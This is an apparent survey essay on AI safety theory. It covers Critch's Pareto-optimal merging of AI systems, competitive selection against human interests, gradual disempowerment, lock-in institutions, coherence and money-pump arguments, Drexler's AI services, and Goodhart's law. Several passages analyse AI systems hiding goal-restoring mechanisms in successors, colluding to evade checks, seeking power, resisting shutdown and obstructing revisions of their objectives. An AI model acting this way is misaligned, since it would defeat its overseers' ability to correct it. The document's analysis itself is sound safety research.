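In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what a successor should do when its founders hold different beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and either split it or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green, and both know that they disagree.

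A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities splits the cake if Alice's weight is between a third and two-thirds, and otherwise gives it all to whoever has the larger weight. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Both would therefore prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it, compared with 20 from a split. No fixed weights produce this behaviour, so when beliefs differ, a fixed weighted sum can leave both parties worse off than they need to be.

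Critch proved that a Pareto optimal successor must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also adjust the weights as it learns:

current weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party's beliefs gave to what the successor has observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After rescaling, these are 90 and 10 per cent. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 for a split. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is the same as Harsanyi's.

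Small differences in forecasting skill can have large effects. In the earlier merger with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, if the first system's beliefs give a probability of 0.5 to what happens each day and the second's give 0.6, the weight on U falls from 0.6 to about 0.2 after ten days. After thirty days it is below 0.01, and the merged system serves the better forecaster almost exclusively.

Whether such a system has one fixed utility function depends on how one describes it. Critch shows that its behaviour would be optimal in a fictitious problem where a hidden coin decides both how the world works and whose utility function counts, but to an observer its priorities would appear to change.

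In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this type and tested it on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with two goals. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed a fifth of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent set off towards goal 2. It turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row, a run about six times as probable under the first party's beliefs as under the second's. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first party had considered that impossible, so the agent gave that party's goal zero weight from then on.

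Desai and colleagues also simulated 100 continuations from each step to estimate what the losing party would expect. In the first world, the second party's expectations held up until the agent turned and then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues point out that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. A merger that both sides welcomed could therefore break down later unless the successor already held the assets that the loser would need in order to leave.

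Advanced AI systems might disagree less than Alice and Bob, because they could exchange evidence before they bargain. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A party with valuable evidence might demand a larger weight in return for sharing it, but Critch leaves that trade for later work.

### Whether systems could carry out a merger

Today's language models contain no explicit utility function that anyone could extract and average with another. If systems' goals consist of many habits and rules of thumb, two systems would first have to agree on a description of their goals, and the successor would inherit any mistake in that description. This objection counts against the weighted average, but it hardly affects Dai's later argument about copies, which only need to share a loyalty.

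Verification is also harder than Dai's comparison suggests. The founders would have to establish what a new and highly capable system will pursue in untested situations. That is the alignment problem, and AI researchers have not solved it even for the systems they build themselves. Each founder would also gain by hiding a mechanism in the successor that later restored that founder's goal, so the others would have to search for one.

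The bargaining raises further difficulties, several of which Critch lists. A plan that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal, so the parties also need a rule for choosing among Pareto optimal plans. Each party will insist on at least what it could get without an agreement, and gains by exaggerating how much that is. The parties may also misreport their beliefs and utilities.

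These obstacles make it likely that the ability to merge would improve gradually. People could then see power becoming concentrated and might react before it went far. AI systems may also take over important institutions while they coordinate only slightly better than people do, in which case systems with different goals would still rely on contracts and law. This is a good argument against an early singleton formed by merger, but a weaker one for the long run, because the gains from merging would remain while the obstacles shrank.

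People could arrange a merger before AI systems are able to do so themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that institutions with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the military means to enforce it. Governments often fail to reach agreements because neither side trusts the other to keep its word. A jointly built enforcer could solve that problem, but its founders might be unable to remove it from power.

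### Competition that makes goals alike

Systems that never merge could still end up with nearly the same utility function. A system that needs allies can gain by visibly changing its own goals. For example, its promise to reward a partner is more credible if breaking the promise would lower its own utility. Such a change is worthwhile by the system's present goal if better treatment from others outweighs the effort it will later put into the new goal. A system has reason to make some of these changes if it has a few strong rivals, but not if it dominates everyone else.

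Competition pushes systems towards the same goal most strongly when many of them need the same scarce resources, have the same technology, cannot survive falling slightly behind and cannot agree to limit their rivalry. Suppose a share p of each system's utility function serves to win allies and deter enemies, and the remaining 1 − p serves its original goal. If a system with p at 0.50 loses partners to one at 0.51, it has to match its rival or disappear. A third system at 0.52 then beats both, and the process continues until p is close to 1. Many systems would still exist, but even a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would have almost the same goal.

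The best goal may, however, depend on which goals the other systems have. Suppose pairs of systems dispute something worth 10. An aggressive system takes all of it from a passive one, two passive systems get 5 each, and two aggressive systems fight and lose 5 each. When half the population is aggressive, both types average 2.5 and neither gains by switching, so competition maintains a mixture. Convergence could also weaken the competition that produces it, because systems with similar goals might find it easier to agree on limits to their rivalry. Sharing a concern for their own individual survival would not make agreement easier, since each would still want resources that the others needed.

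### Selection against human interests

Lasting competition could itself be an attractor. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people would do badly in it. Natural selection operates on systems that compete and vary, as AI systems do. Developers copy successful designs and drop the others, so traits that help a design spread become common even if nobody wanted them. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to behave selfishly, with little regard for humans.

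*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" in a technical sense, to describe traits that expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense. In this sense, a system behaves selfishly if it helps engineers develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder for people to understand, even if it does exactly what the engineers ask.

The speed of this kind of selection depends on how long each round of competition takes. Suppose one design spends part of its income on protecting human interests and its use grows by 8 per cent per round, while a design that spends nothing on them grows by 10 per cent. If the second design starts with 1 per cent of the market and the first has the rest, the second needs about 250 rounds to reach an equal share. That is 250 years if a round takes a year, but less than five years if a round takes a week.

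For now, people do most of the selecting among AI systems. Customers and regulators can reject systems that harm them, much as dog breeders favoured animals that did not bite. Trivedi and colleagues object that selection favours cooperation only where partners meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and can punish cheats before the damage builds up. AI systems often deal with people anonymously or through intermediaries, and a company can retrain a system or hide its ownership behind a shell company. Some of the harm also falls on people who never chose the product.

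Finnveden and colleagues offer a stronger reply. If AI systems are equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals, competition mostly stops favouring some values over others. A system that cares about people could then invest as hard as its ruthless rival and, once it was secure, use what it had gained to help people. Both designs in the example would grow by 10 per cent, so the ruthless one would stay at 1 per cent of the market. The reply is weaker for needs that cannot wait. If a system kept pace by cutting off people's food supply, it would be too late to help them afterwards.

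### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI system being hostile or suddenly becoming much more capable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe. Present trends and incentives would be enough to drive this process. Governments, for example, need their citizens partly because citizens work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government that could get labour, tax revenue and military force from AI systems and the companies that run them would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

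Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar loop in medicine. Junior radiologists who train with AI annotations learn to see the patterns that the AI system detects. Their senior colleagues get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors that the system misses. The system then learns from the doctors' confirmations, and the judgements of junior doctors, senior doctors and the system all become less independent. If people's influence declined in the same way across a society, they would also lose the means of regaining it, which could make disempowerment an attractor.

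*Gradual Disempowerment* does not treat the outcome as inevitable, but it expects that preventing it will take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much more research. *Why do we need social singularity?* extends its criticism of smooth declines to this scenario, arguing that it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. People who are losing their jobs and status still have votes, savings and the ability to strike, and many would use them before it was too late. A decline with interruptions is easier to imagine, because a country that slows down may fall behind one that does not, and a government that fears unrest has a reason to rely more on AI for policing.

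### Tipping into a worse equilibrium

Trivedi and colleagues focus mainly on systems whose designers treat the rest of the world as fixed, as most training methods do. They call optimisation self-undermining when a change that improves a system's performance in training worsens its performance in use. For example, a new pricing strategy might gain 5 if everyone else behaved as before, but provoke reactions that cost 8, for a net loss of 3. The harder a system exploits a regularity in other people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change it.

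The more lasting danger is that the reactions carry a society out of one basin of attraction and into another. For a deployment that does this, Trivedi and colleagues define

equilibrium selection risk = W(old equilibrium) − W(new equilibrium)

where W is a measure of social welfare. To see how this can happen, imagine a market in which honesty pays as long as at least 60 per cent of the traders are honest, and cheating pays otherwise. At first 70 per cent are honest. A new AI trader then exploits honest offers so effectively that 15 out of every 100 traders turn to cheating. Only 55 per cent are now honest, so the rest gradually follow. If welfare drops from 100 to 40, the risk was 60. Withdrawing the AI trader afterwards does not restore the market, because no individual gains by being honest in a market full of cheats.

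The society could stay in the bad equilibrium for a long time even if a better one were more robust. In models where participants sometimes make random mistakes, certain equilibria survive the mistakes and are the most likely outcome in the long run. In some of these models, however, the time to reach them grows exponentially with population size.

A sufficiently capable system might foresee the reactions and plan for them. Trivedi and colleagues reply that forecasts change the behaviour they describe, as in financial markets, where any pattern traders discover disappears once they trade on it. This makes prediction harder but not always impossible. A road authority, for example, can look for a traffic forecast that will still be right after drivers have read it. A system powerful enough to dictate how others respond would have less need to predict their responses, so the argument applies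 mainly to a multipolar world. The argument also does not establish whether the change will be good or bad, since a deployment can move a society to a better equilibrium, in which case the risk as defined is negative.

Another objection is that a single well-aligned system would avoid the races, collusion and deadlock that arise among several. Trivedi and colleagues answer that such a system would be a single point of failure. Yet the losses from competition also strengthen the case for merging, because systems caught in a harmful equilibrium would gain more from a joint successor than systems already trading peacefully.

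### What would make an arrangement permanent

Finnveden and colleagues ask what an institution would need to last for millions of years once AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as people. They argue that such an institution would be feasible for a wide variety of goals, but do not claim that anyone will create one. The technical conditions are that the institution can preserve its goals, build AI systems that pursue them, and keep those systems from drifting.

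Preserving the goals is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a piece of information has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong after a year, and the institution resets all copies each year to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent, and with five it is about 0.001 per cent. Keeping copies in distant places also protects against earthquakes and fires. An institution could store whole AI minds in this way and ask them how its original principles apply to a new problem, which it cannot do with a written constitution.

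Building loyal AI systems requires solving a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive to check because a dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors. To prevent drift, the institution could restart an unchanged copy of an original system for each important decision, give several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their judgements. Copies with less exposure to new ideas could supervise those with more. At the extreme, the institution could halt philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that these methods could practically eliminate drift, but they say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of it.

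The political condition is dominance, meaning that the institution has uncontested military and economic power, at least for a time. It could gain this power if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could then use loyal AI systems to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, or from settling space without permission. Technical advances would not produce this agreement, although jointly built AI systems might make one easier to enforce.

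Past regimes are a poor guide to how long such an institution would survive. Many fell to foreign invasion or to coups by their own soldiers, and others changed when their leaders died or new technologies favoured new values. A world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and loyal AI systems would not stage coups. Ending death from old age might matter less. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

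A permanent institution could leave its policies open to votes or moral reflection, as Bostrom's democratic world republic could. A divided world could also become permanent, for example if independent groups set off into space in different directions and could never again coordinate. Finnveden and colleagues add that values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if no major technologies remained to be invented, people stopped dying of old age, and AI systems took few resources to align and were equally effective whatever their final goals.

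Even a small yearly chance of reaching a permanent state becomes a large one over a long period. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of reaching such a state is 63 per cent over 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent over 5,000. Which state the world ends up in depends on the relative chances of reaching each one. If a permanent democratic federation is twice as likely each year as a permanent dictatorship, and no other permanent state is possible, the chance that the world ends up as a federation is two in three.

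## Arguments over whether an advanced system would maximise one fixed utility function

Many models of conflict and merger between AI systems treat the systems as expected-utility maximisers. The main reason to expect advanced systems to be maximisers is the coherence argument. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent can lose something it values through a series of trades and get nothing in return. Capable agents will avoid such losses, so they will come to behave like maximisers.

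Omohundro (2008) made an early version of the argument in a paper on AI "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and that almost all of them would then protect those functions from modification. A system could represent its goals as a utility function without protecting that function, so the two predictions need separate arguments. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), a web version of his talk, uses "exploitation" to mean losing resources without any compensating benefit by the system's own values.

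### How a money pump works

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates how circular preferences can be exploited with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give onion a higher number than itself. Suppose the diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and £1, and will pay a penny for any swap to a slice they prefer. After swapping to pineapple, then onion, then back to mushroom, the diner has the same kind of slice they started with and only 97p.

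| Trade | Slice afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | £1.00 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | £0.99 |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | £0.98 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | £0.97 |

After 33 rounds the diner has the original slice and one penny. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Any consistent ranking would stop the trades. A diner who ranked onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third would pay two pence to get the onion slice and then refuse further trades.

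The same reasoning applies to quantities. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, buying the machine instead would save two more people and leave $900,000 unspent. An administrator who makes every such improvement will behave roughly as if each life had a fixed price, even without thinking of one.

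Choices under risk can also be inconsistent. In a version of a well-known experiment, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first.

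Yudkowsky turns this inconsistency into a money pump with a switch and a coin. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets $1 million for certain with the switch at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million with the switch at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A now guarantees $1 million, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch at A, the player loses one penny on heads and two on tails.

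A player who looked ahead would foresee the second payment and refuse to pay the first penny. Philosophers have therefore designed money pumps for agents that know every offer in advance, and Johan Gustafsson defends a set of them in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

### From money pumps to maximisation

A 1940s theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern links these examples to expected utility. They proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over prospects satisfy four axioms. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

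| Axiom | Requirement | Possible cost of violating it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Disputed |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Paying to go round in circles |
| Independence | A preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C | Paying to move a switch and move it back |
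| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse | Paying a fixed price to avoid a tiny risk |

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales divides the coherence argument into three claims: violating any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, advanced AI systems will not be exploitable, and knowing that these systems maximise expected utility would help people predict their behaviour. Bales rejects all three as stated but thinks weaker versions may be worth keeping.

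Continuity is the clearest example of an axiom that an agent can violate without suffering a sure loss. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and would pay the same penny to avoid a risk of 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent or any smaller number. This violates continuity, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny. A system built to prevent suffering might behave like this if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. A swindler could promise it an infinite benefit for £100, but the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 had a better use. The exception weakens the coherence argument only to a limited extent, because formal models of agents can do without continuity, although they then predict less.

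### Preferences with gaps

Completeness matters more, because an agent without complete preferences can be consistent without maximising a utility function. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of money would make them prefer that pot. If they still prefer neither after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

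An agent with such a gap can avoid exploitation by following a policy Thornley proposes, which is never to choose anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album. Without the policy, it might then swap the album for the egg alone and lose a dollar for nothing, although its preferences don't force it to make either trade. With the policy, it refuses the egg alone because it has already given up the egg and the dollar, and it keeps the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards, and no utility function represents its preferences.

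Thornley shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. An agent that meets unexpected offers might not always have an acceptable option. The policy also makes behaviour depend on history. Suppose two agents with the same preferences both hold the album. The one that gave up the egg and the dollar for it would refuse to trade it for the egg alone, while the one that started with the album might accept.

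Thornley also reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers usually cite and found that none proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid a sure loss. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses. The "Dutch book" results do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Yudkowsky refers readers to the complete class theorem for the full argument, but that theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

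A commenter replied that every theorem has assumptions and that informal summaries leave some of them out. The commenter also proved a small theorem of the required kind, which shows that an agent cannot have circular preferences if it names a price for every possible swap and no one can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out circular preferences, not incomplete ones. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness may work if the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, but he does not try to settle this.

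### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

Even if every departure from the axioms made an agent exploitable, Bales doubts that developers, market competition and AI systems that help build other AI systems would remove this weakness completely, though all three would tend to remove weaknesses. Company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet few seem to go bankrupt because of it. Preferences become circular if, for example, Alice ranks three options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

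One reason is that a money pump requires somebody who knows about the inconsistent preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. A swindler with that much knowledge usually has easier methods, such as lying, making threats or using better knowledge of the stock market, and these work just as well on a perfect maximiser.

Avoiding exploitation also has drawbacks. The effort could go into other improvements, and a system that distinguishes finely between possible situations could not carry out the computation that exact maximisation requires. Bales adds a less obvious one, which applies when a system designs its own successor. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might, for instance, prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so it would regard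 this as paying for something worse.

Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He suggests that a powerful system's inconsistencies might still be too subtle for people to notice, so it would look to them like a maximiser. This is plausible for trades that people might offer the system, but less so for its behaviour towards rival AI systems, which could search for weaknesses that people would miss.

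The milder claim that competition pushes systems towards coherence is less vulnerable to these objections. Grace (2021) defends a version of it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that this pressure would affect only systems whose own choices could frustrate their preferences. A system that answers questions without caring what happens afterwards may have no such preferences.

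### Why any behaviour fits some utility function

Even if someone proved that advanced systems will maximise expected utility, we could predict very little from that alone. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted a banana at first, then a carrot and then an apple, and got what it wanted each time, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. Any behaviour also maximises some utility function, because one can assign positive utility to everything an agent actually does and zero to everything else.

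The money pump argument therefore requires knowing what the agent cares about. It shows that the diner is making a mistake only if the diner cares about the pizza and the pennies and does not enjoy swapping slices. For this reason, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses an agent that cares only about the state of a simple world at some final time. This excludes utility functions that reward whatever the agent happens to do along the way.

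Bales suggests two ways to narrow down which utility functions future systems might have. Researchers could study what present training methods produce, or argue that capable systems will have fairly simple goals because these take less computation to pursue. Either way, the predictions rest mostly on knowledge about goals and very little on the theorem.

### Consistent goals and fixed goals

A system's preferences can be consistent at every moment and still change over time. Suppose it wants paperclips one day and staples the next, and each day pays a penny to turn the same piece of wire into whichever it wants. Its preferences on any given day could satisfy all four axioms, yet it spends £3.65 a year reshaping the wire. Democracies can behave similarly when one government reverses another's policies, and voters accept the expense because they value being able to change course.

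Omohundro's prediction that systems will protect their utility functions explains why a system that alternates between making paperclips and making staples might settle on one goal. On a paperclip day, the system can see that it will undo its work tomorrow, when its goal changes to making staples, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This reasoning holds only if the system cares on paperclip days about what happens on staple days. If it wants only to have a paperclip by midnight, it has no reason to interfere with its future goals. The system must also be able to control how its goals change, which is difficult if a company can retrain it.

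Some participants in online forums on AI safety argue that the goals of AI systems will normally depend on context. An agent could want one thing while debugging a program and another while comforting a user, without being confused. Their argument rests partly on counting the possible sets of preferences. Suppose an agent rates each of three outcomes as good or bad and can find itself in four contexts. There are 2³ = 8 ways to rate the outcomes if context makes no difference, but 2¹² = 4,096 if the ratings can vary by context. If one of these 4,096 were chosen at random, the probability that it ignored context would be 1 in 512, and this probability falls rapidly as the number of outcomes and contexts grows.

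The goals produced by training are not random, and training could favour a goal that works in many contexts because one such goal is simpler to learn than thousands of separate ones. A system with context-dependent goals can also be described as maximising a fixed utility function over pairs of outcomes and contexts. Whether it fits that description therefore matters less than whether, in one context, it acts to protect its present goal from the goals it will have in others.

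A system can have many goals without those goals changing. One that always aims to make both paperclips and staples can maximise a fixed weighted sum of the two, as a merged successor would, and it could be as dangerous as one that aims to make only paperclips.

Changeable goals would mainly disrupt long plans. If a system has a 1 per cent chance each day of abandoning its plan because its context changes, it has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a ten-day plan but less than a 3 per cent chance of completing a year-long one. A plan to overpower rival AI systems could easily take months. A system that foresaw this problem might write its plan down, hand it to copies that stayed in the original context, or build a successor with a fixed goal. A capable system could realistically do any of these, so changeable goals offer only partial protection.

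### Intelligence as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI need not be an agent with long-term goals. He expects a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Because services can also develop new services, AI research could speed itself up across many separate systems without any of them rewriting itself or seeking more power. Drexler calls the end point of this process "comprehensive AI services".

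A translation service turns one text into another. Greater knowledge improves the translation, but the service has no reason to acquire resources for next year. Similarly, a car could use a superhuman model of what people would approve of to steer to its passenger's chosen destination, and its task would end on arrival. Systems like these can trivially satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rationality. Drexler notes that a system satisfies them if it does nothing, values all outcomes equally or acts only once.

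Combining many AI services does not automatically produce a single utility maximiser. Drexler points out that a group of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, and may even fail to find agreements that would benefit all of them. Clients can use this by having one service propose a plan and a competing service look for faults in it. Such checks depend on the services not colluding. Drexler expects collusion to be avoidable, partly because a service that is a fixed function cannot negotiate.

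The main objection to the view that advanced AI will be a collection of narrow services is that companies have economic reasons to want general agents. An assistant that understands its user's goal can find solutions that nobody trained it to find, while a collection of narrow services needs someone to divide up the work. This advantage grows as tasks become longer and less predictable. A company that wanted an AI chief executive would need a system that chose between actions by their consequences over years, and it would pay developers to build one.

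Companies now use the same general language models for translation, programming and planning, contrary to part of Drexler's forecast. He expected efficient development to strip out abilities that a task did not need, so that a translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. But his more important point concerns goals, and a system with very broad abilities can still work on one bounded task at a time. A company could let an AI system draft its strategy each quarter while directors decided what to adopt, although this would be slower. Competition would push companies to reduce the directors' role wherever the delay was expensive.

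Drexler acknowledges that people could assemble services into a dangerous agent, and that harmful agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident. A service with a bounded task can do damage too. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with people while making conversations last as long as possible.

### The danger without the theorem

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI does not assume that advanced systems maximise utility. It concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people. If such a system's objectives differ from those its developers intended, it may seek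 power in unintended ways, and the developers may be unable to correct it.

A system with preferential gaps could fit this description. For example, a research system might want to cure two diseases and have no preference between the cures, even when one becomes slightly easier to achieve. It cannot be an expected-utility maximiser, but it prefers either cure to none. More laboratories and computers would help it achieve both cures, while being switched off would stop it from achieving either. Thornley's policy would stop it from making foolish trades but not from acquiring laboratories or resisting shutdown. The commenter who disputed Thornley's account of the theorems similarly held that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will be goal-directed, and that plausible arguments of this kind exist. Thornley agreed.

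How much power a system would seek depends on the scope of its goals. Bales describes a utility function that gives one point for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many. A system with that goal would benefit from surviving and from controlling more computers for as long as there were games left to win. A chess program that tries only to win its current game would gain little from either, however well it played. A system with a large but limited goal falls between the two, and it might stop acquiring power once the extra chance of success no longer justified the effort.

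It is unclear whether training on short tasks would produce goals with a wide scope, but human history suggests that it could. Evolution did not select people for caring about events centuries away, yet some people devote their lives to influencing them. Few of these people pursue one aim at the expense of everything else.

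## The mathematics of optimising one objective hard, and designs that limit it

A system that pursues a single goal is most dangerous when the goal is slightly wrong. Developers often have to train AI systems on a proxy objective, and Goodhart's law states that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The loss of reliability depends on the kind of error in the measure and on how strongly it is optimised.

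### Picking the best of many options

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate plans and can see only a proxy score for each:

proxy = true value + error

Suppose the true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average proxy score of about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. The true value and the error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the plan's true value is only about 2.3.

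The developer is disappointed but still does much better than with a random plan, which is worth 0 on average. Choosing from a billion plans would raise the winning plan's score to about 8.6 and its true value to about 4.3. The gap between score and true value widens, but with errors like these, optimising harder still leads to better plans.

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, the best of 1,000 plans typically scores around 40, but its true value averages only about 0.08. With a million plans, that average drops to about 0.003. True values above 5 almost never occur, so a score of 40 nearly always comes from a huge error and is almost no guide to the plan's true value. Picking at random from the top 1 per cent of scores would give an average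 true value of about 0.2, so milder selection does better in this case.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score that an option must reach eventually leaves the accepted options worth no more on average than options picked at random. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, raising the required score increases the average true value of the accepted options without limit. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the heavy-tailed case, since selection there ends up useless but not harmful. Selection does harm only when high scores go together with low true values.

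Whether a proxy's errors are independent of true value matters as much as how heavy their tail is. Suppose a proxy measures very good and very bad plans perfectly and makes errors only about middling ones. If those errors vary more than true value does, the highest scores will go almost entirely to middling plans that the proxy overrates, even though the errors are normally distributed.

Kwa and colleagues examined which case applies to language models using two openly available reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of human judges. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. However, the team did not search all possible texts, and they doubt that the errors are independent of true quality. If the errors do depend on quality, that would help explain why researchers have measured over-optimisation in trained models even though the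 tails seem to be light.

### An objective that leaves something out

A proxy can fail even without random error if it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person always prefers more of each of the world's several attributes, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The robot's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score on those for as long as it can.

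Their example is a recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D):

U = A + B + C + D, where A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The constraint represents users' limited attention. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the system maximises only A + B. Suppose A and B start at 1, and C and D at 7.

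| Stage | A and B | C and D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first because revenue and engagement are scarce and the system can raise them with little loss to the other things the designer values. Beyond the halfway point, each further gain destroys more value than it adds, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start. Someone who ran a trial only to the halfway point would have concluded that the objective was excellent.

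Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. Their second result assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. In that case, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, as long as a missing attribute can fall low enough. In the table the minimum is 0, so the loss stops at 14.1.

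The result assumes that the robot optimises completely, that nobody changes its objective, that all the attributes compete for the same resources, and that the trade-off between them gets worse as the robot continues. If the person always valued a unit of revenue as much as the diversity it displaced, the robot could keep exchanging one for the other without doing harm. The assumption about shared resources is the least realistic for today's systems. A chess program does not use up anyone's food, so leaving food out of its objective is harmless. The assumption becomes more plausible as a system gains control of land, energy and factories, so the model describes a dominant system better than a less powerful one.

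Suppose instead that the designer can revise the robot's objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that are currently worth most for the resources they take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility then rises in every interval until the attributes are equally valuable at the margin, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. In the example, the designer would stop at 20. The robot must also not obstruct the revisions, but a robot that cares only about its present objective has a reason to obstruct them.

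### How much a complete objective would have to contain

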